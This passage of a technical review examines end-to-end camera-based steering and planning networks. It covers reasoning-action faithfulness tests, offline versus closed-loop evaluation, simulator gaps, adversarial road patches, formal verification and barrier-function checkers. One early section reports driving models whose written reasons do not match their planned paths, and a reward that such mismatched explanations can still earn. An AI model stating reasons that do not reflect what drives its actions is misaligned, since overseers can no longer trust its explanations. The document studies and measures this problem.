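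NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and receives rewards for good ones. One reward was 1 if the stated manoeuvre matched the planned path in both speed and direction, and 0 otherwise. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that this training improved the match by 37%. However, a model that slowed because of the brake lights of the car ahead would still receive this reward if it wrote that it was slowing for a pedestrian, because the stated manoeuvre would match the path. A second reward compared the model's explanation with the labelled reason, which is not necessarily what caused the model's action.

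Training with written reasons reduced the average error of the best of six proposed paths on difficult scenes from 0.994 m to 0.868 m. This doesn't prove that the written reasons control the path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, warns that a faster model may keep the gains from such training even if its stated reasons are not the true ones.

A direct test changes the words and leaves the images alone. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models. They let each model write its reason, replaced the text with an edited version, and had the model plan again. A model may react to any new wording, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning. The effect of an edit is

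Δ = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

where D is the average distance between two planned paths. If reversing the decision moves the path by 0.7 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.1 m, the change in meaning accounts for 0.6 m. The table gives this effect in metres, with the effect of blanking the cameras for comparison.

| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
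|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 0.022 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 0.112 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 0.070 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 0.475 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing text than to text with a different meaning. Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded substantially to all three changes of meaning, with effects between 14% and 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras, so its text has some influence on its path. These percentages are not the text's share of the decision, because blank images are a drastic and unfamiliar input. A small response is not necessarily a fault, since a good planner might rely on its cameras when the text calls for a stop for a pedestrian who isn't there.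 In that case, though, the text would not be the reason for the planner's action.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited words matched the path. For scenes in which a model's words described a move to the left or right, they recorded the side on which the path ended. AutoVLA's path matched its words in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-R1's path matched in 59 of 121 scenes and Alpamayo 1.5's in 71 of 155, no better than chance. The version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested had not been through the reinforcement learning, but Alpamayo 1.5 had.

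The measure may be unfair to the Alpamayo models, which often describe small shifts within a lane. On a right-hand bend with a radius of 500 m, a lane-following path ends 3.6 m to the right of the car's initial heading after 60 m, so a path shifted half a metre to the left would still end on the right. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which studies this kind of check as a run-time monitor, describes the same difficulty in comparing words that often refer to the scene with a path that is a list of coordinates. Even so, the effects of left and right bends should roughly cancel out over many scenes. For Alpamayo 1.5, the median endpoints of the "left" and "right" paths were only 0.01 m apart, which is hard to explain by bends alone.

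In the remaining test, Manalu and colleagues edited the images to erase the object that a model had given as its reason, along with its shadow and reflections, and had the model generate a new reason and path. None of the new reasons referred to the erased object as present, but the path did not always match the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the edit, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same. The paper doesn't report how many such cases there were. It also doesn't report results for erasing objects that the model had not mentioned, which would show whether the named objects matter more than others.

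Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, compared the reasoning and driving of 13 models. They asked 7,285 questions about causes in road scenes, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. Across the models, the correlation between correct answers and path error was −0.1. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.6 and 0.5, so this is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated. In a single scene, they gave Alpamayo 1.5 several contradictory reasons, and its path did not change. That scene was probably not typical, because the larger study by Manalu and colleagues found an effect on average.

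Developers can also train for faithfulness. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a planner trained on about 100,000 scenes with a reward that combines path accuracy, the format of the reasoning and a second model's estimate of the reasoning's faithfulness. The paper uses another language model, Gemini, to evaluate the result. Such a judge can catch contradictions between the reasoning and the path, but without an experiment on the planner it can't tell whether a plausible reason is the true one.

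### Whether any of this has found motion or disparity

None of these studies has identified visual motion or disparity as a cue for steering. The Waymo study could not have, because its planner receives a single frame from a single camera. The planner learned to estimate depth as an additional training task, but only from perspective and other cues within one image.

GTRS comes closer because its input combines images from two moments. Motzkus and Bernhard found one feature that marked the car ahead in the earlier image and another that marked it in the later one, and took this as a hint that the planner distinguishes the two times. To measure the car's motion, the planner would also have to compare its size or position between the images, and the two features do not show that it does. Motzkus and Bernhard could test for this by changing the car's size only in the earlier image and checking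 whether the planned braking changes.

The verbal explanations don't identify which visual cue the model used. An explanation such as "slowing because the car ahead is braking" would be the same whether the model responded to the car growing in the image or to its brake lights. The object-removal test can't separate these cues either, because erasing the car from every frame removes its shape, position, lights and motion together.

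An engineer could study the planner's response to disparity by adding an intervention to the earlier stereo test, in which doubling the camera spacing doubles every disparity. If the planner swerves earlier with the doubled spacing, the engineer would find the features that changed, hold them at their original strengths, and run the same images again. If the early swerve disappears, the response to disparity passes through those features. If it remains, the response passes through other features or through the reconstruction error.

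## Simulation and test-track evidence

When a network steers the car, each of its errors changes the next image it receives. Suppose the front wheels point 0.2 degrees too far to the right in every frame. In an open-loop test the error stays at 0.2 degrees, because every image comes from a position that the human driver kept close to the lane centre. In a closed-loop test, the car starts to turn. Its sideways drift is roughly

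y = δv²t² / 2L

where δ is the steering error in radians, v the speed, t the time and L the distance between the axles. At 15 m/s with L = 2.7 m, the car is 0.15 m off course after one second, 0.58 m after two and 1.3 m after three.

A sound network corrects drift because the camera image shows that the car is off-centre. A network trained on well-centred driving has had few such images to learn from, and its error may grow as the car moves further from the centre. The pattern of errors matters as well as their size. If errors averaging 0.2 degrees in size alternated between right and left in successive frames, the car would hardly leave its path.

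### Open-loop error and driving success

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) examines how well open-loop error predicts driving performance. The researchers trained 45 networks in the CARLA simulator, varying the training data, design and training procedure, and tested each network at several stages of training. The networks controlled only the steering, while a program with full information about the simulated town controlled the speed. The researchers compared each network's error on recordings with its success rate over 25 drives in a new town and new weather.

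The correlation between mean squared error and success rate was only 0.39 in magnitude, so error accounts for about 15% of the variation in success rate. The group calculated this for the half of the networks with the lowest error. Excluding the others tends to reduce a correlation, but a developer would be choosing among these low-error networks. When the recordings included two side-facing cameras, the magnitude rose to 0.77. As in PilotNet's training, the side views approximate the view from a car that is off course, so they test whether the network would steer back.

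Better error measures also raised the correlation, to 0.61 for absolute error and 0.65 for the share of frames in which the network chose the wrong general direction (left, straight or right). Adding up the errors over successive frames did no better, which is surprising because the sum should capture drift. In one pair of networks with similar open-loop error, one completed most of its drives and the other crashed in every trial, usually because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way. Such mistakes are brief, so they barely affect the average error.

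Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison on longer routes with 82 versions of a planner that uses a camera, with or without lidar. This time the wrong-direction measure had a correlation of only 0.22 with driving score. Their proposed measure, which gives more weight to errors in frames where the network is uncertain, reached 0.69. They optimised the weights that combine its parts, so it may do less well on new networks. On a small real car driving longer outdoor routes, plain absolute error predicted driving score better than the proposed measure did.

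In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared offline (open-loop) and online (closed-loop) tests scenario by scenario. They ran three public steering networks through 90 scenarios in PreScan, a commercial simulator. They accepted an open-loop result if the average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and a closed-loop result if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre.

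| Network | Acceptable in both tests | Acceptable only open-loop | Acceptable only closed-loop | Unacceptable in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

In nearly all the disagreements, the open-loop test missed a lane departure. In one scenario, the steering error was below 1 degree in every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the lane centre.

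The number of disagreements depends partly on the 2.5-degree limit, which is generous. The limit corresponds to a car drifting about a metre to one side when it travels in a straight line 2.5 degrees off course for 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. If the front wheels were held 2.5 degrees off for the same time, the drift formula gives about 4 m. With a stricter limit, the open-loop test would have caught more of the departures. But the correlation between open-loop error and distance from the lane centre doesn't depend on the limit, and it was below 0.5 for all three networks. Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as road type or weather, in which the open-loop test would be enough, but no rule predicted agreement between the tests with more than 71% accuracy.

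### Closed-loop benchmarks

Many recent camera-based planners report results on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA that cover 44 kinds of traffic situation. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) explains that the driving score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction, and that the success rate is the share of routes the car completes without any infraction. For example, a car that completes 80% of a route, hits another vehicle (0.60) and runs a red light (0.70) has a driving score of 80 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 33.6.

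A planner can have a moderate driving score but a very low success rate. In the comparison in *VECTOR-Drive* (2026), an older planner called TCP has a driving score of 40.70 but completes only 33 of the 220 routes (15%) cleanly. Even DriveMoE, which did far better than CausalVAD, failed on 113 routes.

Bench2Drive results from different papers may not be comparable, because the benchmark has two scoring protocols. Under one, each penalty for driving too slowly multiplies the score by 0.70, so two penalties reduce a perfect 100 to 49. The other counts slow driving in a separate efficiency measure, so the score stays at 100. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found a more basic fault in the benchmark's comfort measure. Across eight models, it had a correlation of 0.97 with the time the car spent standing still. Their corrected version reduced the correlation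 to 0.06. The fault matters for networks that copy past motion, because a car that stops and never starts again would score well on comfort.

Newer benchmarks include scenes chosen to be unusual. *BLUE* (2026) tests its model on Fail2Drive, which has 100 standard routes and 100 rare, difficult ones. Much worse performance on the rare routes could be a sign that the network relies on a shortcut, but it could also occur because those routes are harder.

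### Searching for failures

A fixed set of routes contains only the difficulties its designers thought of, so researchers have written programs that look for others. An influential early example is DeepTest, which Yuchi Tian and colleagues published in 2018. It altered recorded road images by adding fog, rain or blur, or by changing the brightness, and checked whether the network's steering stayed close to its original value. The correct steering should be about the same in fog as in clear weather, so nobody had to label the new images. DeepTest found thousands of errors in three networks from a competition run by Udacity. But fog obscures lane paint, road edges and distant cars together, so an error in fog does not show which cue the network lost.

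Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) point out in *Mind the Gap!* that DeepTest was also open-loop. Later search programs therefore run whole drives in a simulator. Each program represents a scenario as a list of values, such as the curvature of each bend, the weather and the speed of the car ahead. It runs a batch of scenarios and scores each by how close the car came to leaving its lane. It then alters or combines the most dangerous ones to make a new batch and repeats the process.

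The program needs this guidance because it can't test every combination of scenario attributes. Ul Haq and colleagues describe a scenario with 32 attributes, which gives more than 2³² (about 4 billion) combinations. A single run can take 20 minutes, and at that rate one computer would need over 160,000 years to test them all.

Some failures that a search finds may come from the simulator rather than the network. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) addresses this by repeating a search for failures of a camera-based pedestrian detector in a second simulator. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, cites several cases in which simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system. It distinguishes false alarms, simulated failures that do not occur in reality, from false confidence, where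 the simulator misses real failures.

Stocco and colleagues found signs that simulation can both understate and overstate failures on a physical car. They tested three lane-keeping networks in a 1:16-scale model car and its simulated twin, using damaged images and images altered to mislead the networks. Damaged images caused more failures, and worse ones, on the physical car than in simulation, while misleading images caused fewer. The steering predictions were statistically indistinguishable between the two cars, but the paths differed. The physical car drove slowly on a closed track without traffic, so these results can't be used to estimate how often failures found in simulation would recur on full-size cars.

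Repeating only the simulated failures on a test track reveals false alarms but not the failures that the simulation missed. Suppose a network fails in 50 of 1,000 simulated scenarios, and 40 of these failures also occur on the track. If the network would also fail on the track in 2% of the other 950 scenarios, the tester has missed 19 real failures. Estimating their number requires repeating a sample of the successful simulated drives on the track as well.

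### Which cues the simulator has to reproduce

Some approval rules require manufacturers to show that their simulator is credible. For a learned steering controller, the simulator has to reproduce the cues that the network uses, including any shortcuts, but it does not have to look real in every respect.

Ul Haq and colleagues give a small example of how knowing the cues helps. They converted real test images to grey and found that the networks' steering changed by no more than 0.006 degrees on average, so they didn't try to match the simulator's colours to those of the real road. This is sound for these three networks, but another network might use colour to tell grass from asphalt.

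Errors in a simulator's stereo geometry are harder to see than wrong colours. Suppose a simulator draws lane paint perfectly but places its two cameras 0.27 m apart, while those on the car are 0.30 m apart. Every disparity is then 10% too small. A network that relies on disparity will estimate that an obstacle 30 m away is about 33 m away and react too late, so it may fail the test even if it is sound. The error will not affect a network that steers only by paint.

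Motion blur can cause a similar problem. For a camera 1.5 m above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a mark on the road 10 m ahead moves down the image at 300 pixels per second when the car travels at 20 m/s. An exposure of a hundredth of a second smears it over 3 pixels. If the simulator draws sharp frames, a network that had learned to judge speed from blur would receive images that suggest a stationary car.

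A bad network can also pass simulation tests. If a network steers by the kerb instead of the lane markings, and every kerb in the simulator is clean and unbroken, the simulated car will stay in its lane. The failure appears only on a real street where the kerb disappears at a driveway.

Toromanoff and colleagues built a simulator in which this problem is easy to trace. It plays recorded video, calculates where the network would have taken the car, and warps each image to match the new position. Like PilotNet's warping, this assumes flat ground below the horizon, and it treats everything above the horizon as infinitely far away. Lane paint on a flat road therefore moves correctly, but objects that rise above the road are distorted. If the camera is 0.5 m above the ground with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and the simulated car moves half a metre to the left, the whole of a parked car 10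 m ahead should shift 50 pixels to the right. In the simulator, the bottoms of its tyres shift 50 pixels, points 0.25 m above the ground shift 25, and everything above camera height does not move.

Toromanoff and colleagues argue that these distortions do not affect the parts of the image that matter for steering, which they take to be the road and the distant view. They may well be right, but they assume that the network relies on those cues. If the network uses parked cars to position the vehicle, its score in this simulator is unreliable.

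Newer simulators build a three-dimensional model of a scene from real recordings and render it from wherever the network steers the car. This should give parked cars the right parallax, at least near the recorded path. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and tests it in three such simulators, AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey. It resamples the images for each planner it compares to match the camera positions and frame timing of that planner's training data. Without the timing adjustment, a planner trained at 20 frames per second would receive images with twice the usual motion between frames in AlpaSim, which runs at 10.

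In those AlpaSim tests, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. If the network brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may hit it even though a real driver would have slowed down. Realistic images also don't establish which cues the network uses. Lambertenghi and colleagues note in their review that reducing a visual difference does not establish that the system behaves the same in simulation and in reality. Only 61 of the 235 studies they reviewed report measurements from more than one of four areas: sensor images, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

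A more direct check would measure how much the network relies on each cue in real and simulated images. Suppose that moving the lane lines 0.3 m changes the steering by 2 degrees in real images but by only half a degree in simulated images of the same road. The simulator then isn't credible for that network, however realistic it looks. Like any cue experiment, this check covers only the listed cues and one version of the network.

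### Measured gaps between simulated and real driving

Ul Haq and colleagues measured the gap between simulated and real driving for single images. They matched 92 simulated sequences with stretches of real driving that required similar steering, and counted a pair as consistent if the network's average errors on the two differed by less than 2.5 degrees. By this measure, 95.6% of the pairs were consistent for the Autumn network, 96.7% for Komanda and 66.3% for Chauffeur. The limit is again generous, because the networks' average errors on the full set of real recordings were only about 0.9 to 1.4 degrees. In every inconsistent pair, Chauffeur's error was larger on the simulated images. The researchers suggest that Chauffeur had adapted too closely to the texture of real images, while Autumn, which works from optical flow, had not.

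In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) measured the gap in closed-loop driving and separated the effect of the images from that of the car. They trained a PilotNet-style network on 50 real laps driven by a small car that had to follow the lane and avoid obstacles in one room. They then tested the network with different mixtures of real and simulated parts. The table shows the network's failures on a difficult layout in that room and on a track in a new room.

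| Car | Camera images | Failures in the familiar room | Failures in the new room |
|---|---|---|---|
| simulated | simulated | 5 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
| real | simulated | 5 of 5 | – |
| real | real, with simulated obstacles added | 0 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| real | real | 0 of 5 | 3 of 3 |

The full simulation wrongly failed a network that could drive in the familiar room and passed one that could not drive in the new room. The simulated car turned left too sharply, with a radius of 0.98 m instead of 1.79 m. This can't be the main cause of the errors, because in the familiar room the network failed even in the real car when it was given simulated images.

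Nobody identified the cue responsible. The simulated rooms had photographs of the real floors and matching lane markings, but these were not enough to expose the problem in simulation. The new room had a more cluttered background, and Lambertenghi and colleagues think the simulator's static scenery hid the effect of such changes. Replacing only the background in the real images would test this explanation. With three to five runs per test condition, the failure rates are rough, but the contrast is unlikely to be due to chance.

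Toromanoff and colleagues tested steering networks in a simulator and then on a full-size car on a track. The simulator recorded a failure whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the human driver's path, and counted each failure as six seconds of non-autonomous driving. The best networks drove autonomously 99.5% of the time on urban roads, which is about three failures in 56 minutes. In sharp turns, the best figure was 87.5%, or ten failures in eight minutes. These scores predicted the first runs on a real car poorly because of the mismatch in camera calibration.

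After further training on images from a test track, the car completed more than 50 laps without human intervention. The track had a row of traffic cones and two sharp turns where the group had covered the lane lines, so the network could steer there without them. However, the network had trained on about 360,000 images of the same track and might have learned to recognise fences, buildings or other landmarks. The laps are good evidence that the car could drive this track in varied light and weather. A second track with the same bends but different surroundings would have been a better test of whether the network had learned to follow a road.

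### Small changes to the road surface

Security researchers have found that minor changes to the road can mislead camera-based lane keeping. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab placed a few small stickers on the ground, and a Tesla with automatic steering followed them into the oncoming lane. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) used a computer to design patches that looked like dirt on the asphalt, then tested them against openpilot in 80 scenarios based on recorded drives. The patches made the car leave its lane in more than 97% of the scenarios, within about a second on average, which is faster than most drivers can react.

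A driver would probably have ignored the patches, since the real lane lines were still visible. The network therefore responded to patterns that no engineer had specified as a cue and that an ordinary test set is unlikely to contain. The 97% figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary dirt or repairs would mislead the car, because a computer had searched for the most misleading patterns and the testers did not put a patch on a public road. To estimate that rate, a tester would have to photograph a large random sample of stained and patched roads and run the network on the images in a closed loop.

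## Mathematical proofs and run-time limits on steering

However many stained roads a tester photographs, the network will encounter others. Formal verification replaces the sample with a proof about every image in a defined set. For a steering network, the usual property is

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε whenever no pixel of x′ differs from x by more than r

where x is a recorded image, x′ an altered copy, f the steering output and ε the largest acceptable change in steering. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019) includes properties of this kind for DroNet, a network that steers a drone from images of 200 by 200 grey pixels. No pixel may change by more than 2, and the steering has to stay within 10 degrees of its original value. If pixel values are whole numbers, each of the 40,000 pixels can take up to five values, so the number of altered copies has nearly 28,000 digits. Testing them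 one by one is impossible.

### How a verifier bounds the steering

In bound propagation, a verifier starts with the range of values allowed for each pixel and calculates a range for each unit in the network, until it has a range for the steering. The difficult step is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Suppose a tiny network receives one pixel p with brightness between 0.4 and 0.6. It computes a = 10p − 4 and b = 10p − 5, and steers by a − max(0, b) degrees. The value of a lies between 0 and 2, and max(0, b) lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting these ranges gives −1 to 2 degrees, which is too wide because a and b depend on the same pixel and can't vary separately.

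Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, keep track of such dependencies by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. If b lies between a negative l and a positive u, the upper line is u(b − l)/(u − l). In the example this is (b + 1)/2, which equals a/2. The ReLU's output is never less than b, which equals a − 1. The steering is therefore at least a − a/2, which can't fall below 0, and at most a − (a − 1) = 1. The range of 0 to 1 degree is exact here.

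In a large network, the gaps between the lines and the true function add up, so the calculated range is usually wider than the true one. It is never narrower, so if the calculated range is within the limit, that proves the true range is too. If the calculated range exceeds the limit, the network may still be safe, and the verifier can split the set of images into smaller sets and try again.

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied bound propagation to four small steering networks with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. Bound propagation takes more computation on larger networks, so they trained each small network to imitate a larger PilotNet-style network, which they did not verify. The two highway networks received images of only 84 by 28 pixels, and all four networks controlled only steering. Software is another obstacle, because α,β-CROWN, a leading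 verifier, needed modification before it could handle a network that outputs numbers rather than categories, according to *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024).

### Why a pixel limit does not cover fog or worn paint

If a lane line with a brightness of 200 wears off completely, exposing asphalt with a brightness of 100, its pixels change by 100. The verifier therefore has to allow every pixel to change by up to 100, which also lets any patch of asphalt rise to 200. The set of allowed images then includes some in which the real line has disappeared and a new one leads off the road. A network that steers by lane lines should respond to some of those images, so the proof fails even if the network handles worn paint well. With a limit of 2, the proof may succeed, but the set contains no images of worn paint, fog or darkness.

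A successful proof also does not show whether the network uses the road to decide how to steer. A network that ignored its camera and always steered straight ahead would satisfy every pixel limit, because its output never changes.

Ghalan and colleagues therefore defined a set of images around a realistic disturbance. At each point along two roads in the CARLA simulator, they rendered the same view in clear weather and in fog, at night or in low sun. They blended the two images as

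x(s) = x_clear + s(x_disturbed − x_clear)

where s runs from 0 to 1. The verifier has one unknown number to consider at each point instead of thousands of pixels. The group divided its range into 16 pieces and calculated how far the steering could move from its clear-weather value.

The limit on steering error was about 0.84 degrees, the error that would use up the car's 0.668 m lane margin in 1.85 seconds at 20 mph (8.9 m/s). The 1.85 seconds was fitted to the highway drives and reused on the second road, an urban arterial. A network was "certified" if its steering change, averaged over all the points on the route, could not exceed the limit. The table compares certification with drives in the simulator.

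| Road and training data | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | stayed in lane, certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Highway, all conditions | stayed in lane, certified | stayed in lane, certified | stayed in lane, certified |
| Arterial, clear only | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, all conditions | stayed in lane, not certified | stayed in lane, not certified | stayed in lane, certified |

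The agreement is good, but the certificate is weaker than it sounds because errors can cancel out or be diluted in the average. If the steering were wrong by 5 degrees at 20 of the arterial's 133 points and unchanged at the rest, the average error would be 0.75 degrees, which is within the limit. Yet a 5-degree error held for 1.85 seconds would take the car 4 m sideways. The group had first tried the worst single image, but this rejected networks that drove well.

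One result suggests that the average hides failures. On the arterial, the clear-trained network left its lane on every foggy lap, although its average steering change at full fog was only 0.69 of the limit. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure lay between the test cases, because the change reaches 1.01 of the limit at s = 0.41. But they drove the laps at full fog, so an intermediate strength can't explain why the car left its lane. They plan closed-loop tests at intermediate strengths.

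The blended images also differ from real fog, which hides distant objects more than near ones. If full fog leaves 10% of a distant line's contrast, fog of half the density leaves about 32%, but an equal blend of the clear and full-fog images leaves 55%. The group had tried a physical formula for fog, but the network reacted far more strongly to images made with it than to the simulator's fog. The certificates apply only at 20 mph, even on the highway. At 60 mph, the same 0.84-degree error would use up the lane margin in 0.62 seconds.

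A verifier can also check whether a network is robust to camera movement. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) does this for networks that classify small images. For networks that recognise handwritten digits or everyday objects, between 48% and 73% of cases were provably robust when the camera could roll by up to 5 degrees, but only between 2% and 10% were when it could pitch by the same amount. For a traffic-sign network, no cases were provably robust under any movement tested. None of these networks steers a car, but pitch also matters on the road because a car's nose dips when it brakes.

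### Proving that an aircraft stays on the runway

A bound on the steering for separate images doesn't settle where the vehicle will go in a closed loop. The best-known closed-loop proof concerns TaxiNet, a network that helps a taxiing aircraft follow the centre of a runway. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, used a simulated Cessna moving at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. Software shrinks each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels. From these, TaxiNet estimates p, the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and θ, its heading error in degrees. A fixed formula then gives the steering angle:

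φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

The proof needs a description of every image the camera could produce at each position. A geometric model can calculate the image from the position of the camera, but Katz and colleagues note that complicated real scenes often have no such exact formula. They used a generator instead, which is a network that produces an artificial image from p, θ and two extra numbers. The extra numbers stand for variations such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. The generator learned from 10,000 simulator images of one 200-metre stretch of runway. The calculation then went roughly as follows:

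1. Join the generator to TaxiNet, which gives a single network with 4 inputs instead of 128 pixels.
2. Divide the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells.
3. For each cell, find the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause.
4. Use the aircraft's equations of motion to list every cell it could reach in the next time step.
5. Repeat the last step to find out whether the aircraft could leave the runway and where it ends up.

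The group proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere between the edges with a reasonably small heading error. If the heading error is at most 10 degrees, the aircraft also reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The calculation was inconclusive for some cells where the aircraft starts near an edge, pointing outwards. Ordinary simulation could not have provided these guarantees because it covers only the starting points tested.

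The guarantee holds only for images the generator can produce. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer had already searched for likely sequences of image disturbances that would make the taxiing network fail, and found sequences of noise that made it steer the aircraft off the runway. The later proof is consistent with this result because the generator was not built to produce such noise.

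Katz and colleagues checked the generator by measuring the distance from each training image to the nearest image it could produce. The check is sensible, but it can't show what the training images lack, such as snow or another runway. The group also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8, because extreme values often produced flawed images. This made the set of images more realistic but smaller.

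The proof can also miss a shortcut if the generator reproduces it. If the same skid mark always appeared at a certain distance from the centreline in the training images, the generator would learn to draw it there. A network that steered by skid marks could then pass verification but fail after the airport cleaned the runway.

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, tightened the TaxiNet calculation by following two time steps at once. The final region near the centreline shrank from 661 cells to 240. They also studied a simulated car that brakes for a stopped vehicle, dividing the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With 20 braking commands per second, they proved 2,669 cells safe and found 3,463 unsafe in simulation, which left 3,868 undecided. With five commands per second, the car braked slightly worse but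 the undecided share fell from 38.7% to 3.5%, so a developer who wanted a proof would have a reason to choose the worse controller. They caution that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) applies a similar image model to road driving, one that can include changes in brightness and motion blur. The method builds each set from samples within two standard deviations of the average, then enlarges it slightly. This keeps the set manageable but leaves out the rarest scenes, where a shortcut is most likely to fail.

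### Checkers and barrier functions

Another approach is to leave the network unexplained and limit what its commands can do to the car. A checker receives each command and changes the unsafe ones. The checker doesn't need information about which cues the network used, but it usually needs the car's position.

A control barrier function is a formula for such a checker. Let h be the distance from the car to the lane boundary, and let ḣ be the rate at which it changes. The rule is

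ḣ ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. If γ is 1 per second, a car 0.8 m from the boundary may approach it at no more than 0.8 m/s, and a car 0.2 m away at no more than 0.2 m/s. The permitted speed falls to zero at the boundary, so a car that obeys the rule never crosses it. The checker chooses the command closest to the network's own that satisfies the rule. This is a real guarantee, provided that h is correct, the equations describe the car accurately and the tyres can deliver the required turn.

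*Towards Safety Assured End-to-End Vision-Based Control for Autonomous Racing* (Kalaria, Lin and Dolan, 2023) uses a more elaborate barrier rule of this kind, because steering affects a car's position only by turning the car and so changing its heading. The paper tests the rule in the CARLA simulator and on a one-tenth-scale car. On the small car's fastest line, which runs close to the track edges, the network completed a lap after four rounds of training with the barrier and after nine without it.

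The barrier was useful but gave no absolute guarantee. Kalaria and colleagues required each condition to hold with 95% probability and allowed violations at a penalty so that the calculation would always have a solution. In one simulated run with the barrier active, the car did not finish the lap.

### How much time a steering limit buys

A simpler guard limits how hard and how suddenly the system can steer. It doesn't need data on the car's position in the lane. In openpilot, a deployed system developed by comma.ai, separate safety software checks commands before they reach the car. On cars that accept steering commands as torque, this software limits the torque and how fast it can change. These limits are meant to stop the car from changing its path too quickly for the driver to react.

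A lane 3.5 m wide leaves a centred car 1.9 m wide with a margin of 0.8 m on each side. If a wrong command adds a sideways acceleration a, the car moves y = ½at² in t seconds. With a = 1 m/s², it uses up the margin in

t = √(2 × 0.8 / 1) ≈ 1.3 seconds

Ghalan and colleagues cite about 1.5 seconds as the time drivers take to react to a surprise. By then the car has moved 1.1 m sideways and is drifting at 1.5 m/s. If the driver then steers back at 2 m/s², the car moves another 0.6 m before the drift stops and ends up about 0.9 m over the line. In the dirty-road simulations by Sato and colleagues, openpilot left its lane even sooner, after about a second on average.

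Under these assumptions, the driver can keep the car in its lane only if the wrong command adds no more than about 0.55 m/s² of lateral acceleration. A limit that low on all steering would make the system useless on many bends. At 30 m/s, a bend with a radius of 500 m requires 1.8 m/s². A limit high enough for this bend would also allow an error of 1.8 m/s² on a straight road, which would use up the margin in 0.9 seconds.

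Limiting how quickly the steering changes helps a little. If the extra acceleration takes one second to build up to 1 m/s², the car reaches the line after about 1.7 seconds instead of 1.3. An attentive driver then has 0.2 seconds left to correct the car's path, and a distracted one may have none. The limit also delays correct steering, for instance around an obstacle.

In a driverless car, nobody is there to take over, so a steering limit only delays the departure from the lane. Another automatic system must detect and correct the error. If it responds in 0.3 seconds and steers back at 2 m/s², the 1 m/s² error moves the car only about 7 cm. For an automatic checker, recognising that the command is wrong is therefore harder than responding in time.

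### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Some checkers use the image itself to detect danger. One common design uses a second network trained to compress and rebuild images from normal driving, and raises an alarm when that network rebuilds a new image badly. Another, used by Kalaria and colleagues, runs the driving network several times with random units switched off and treats disagreement between the outputs as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. Neither method requires a list of the driving network's cues.

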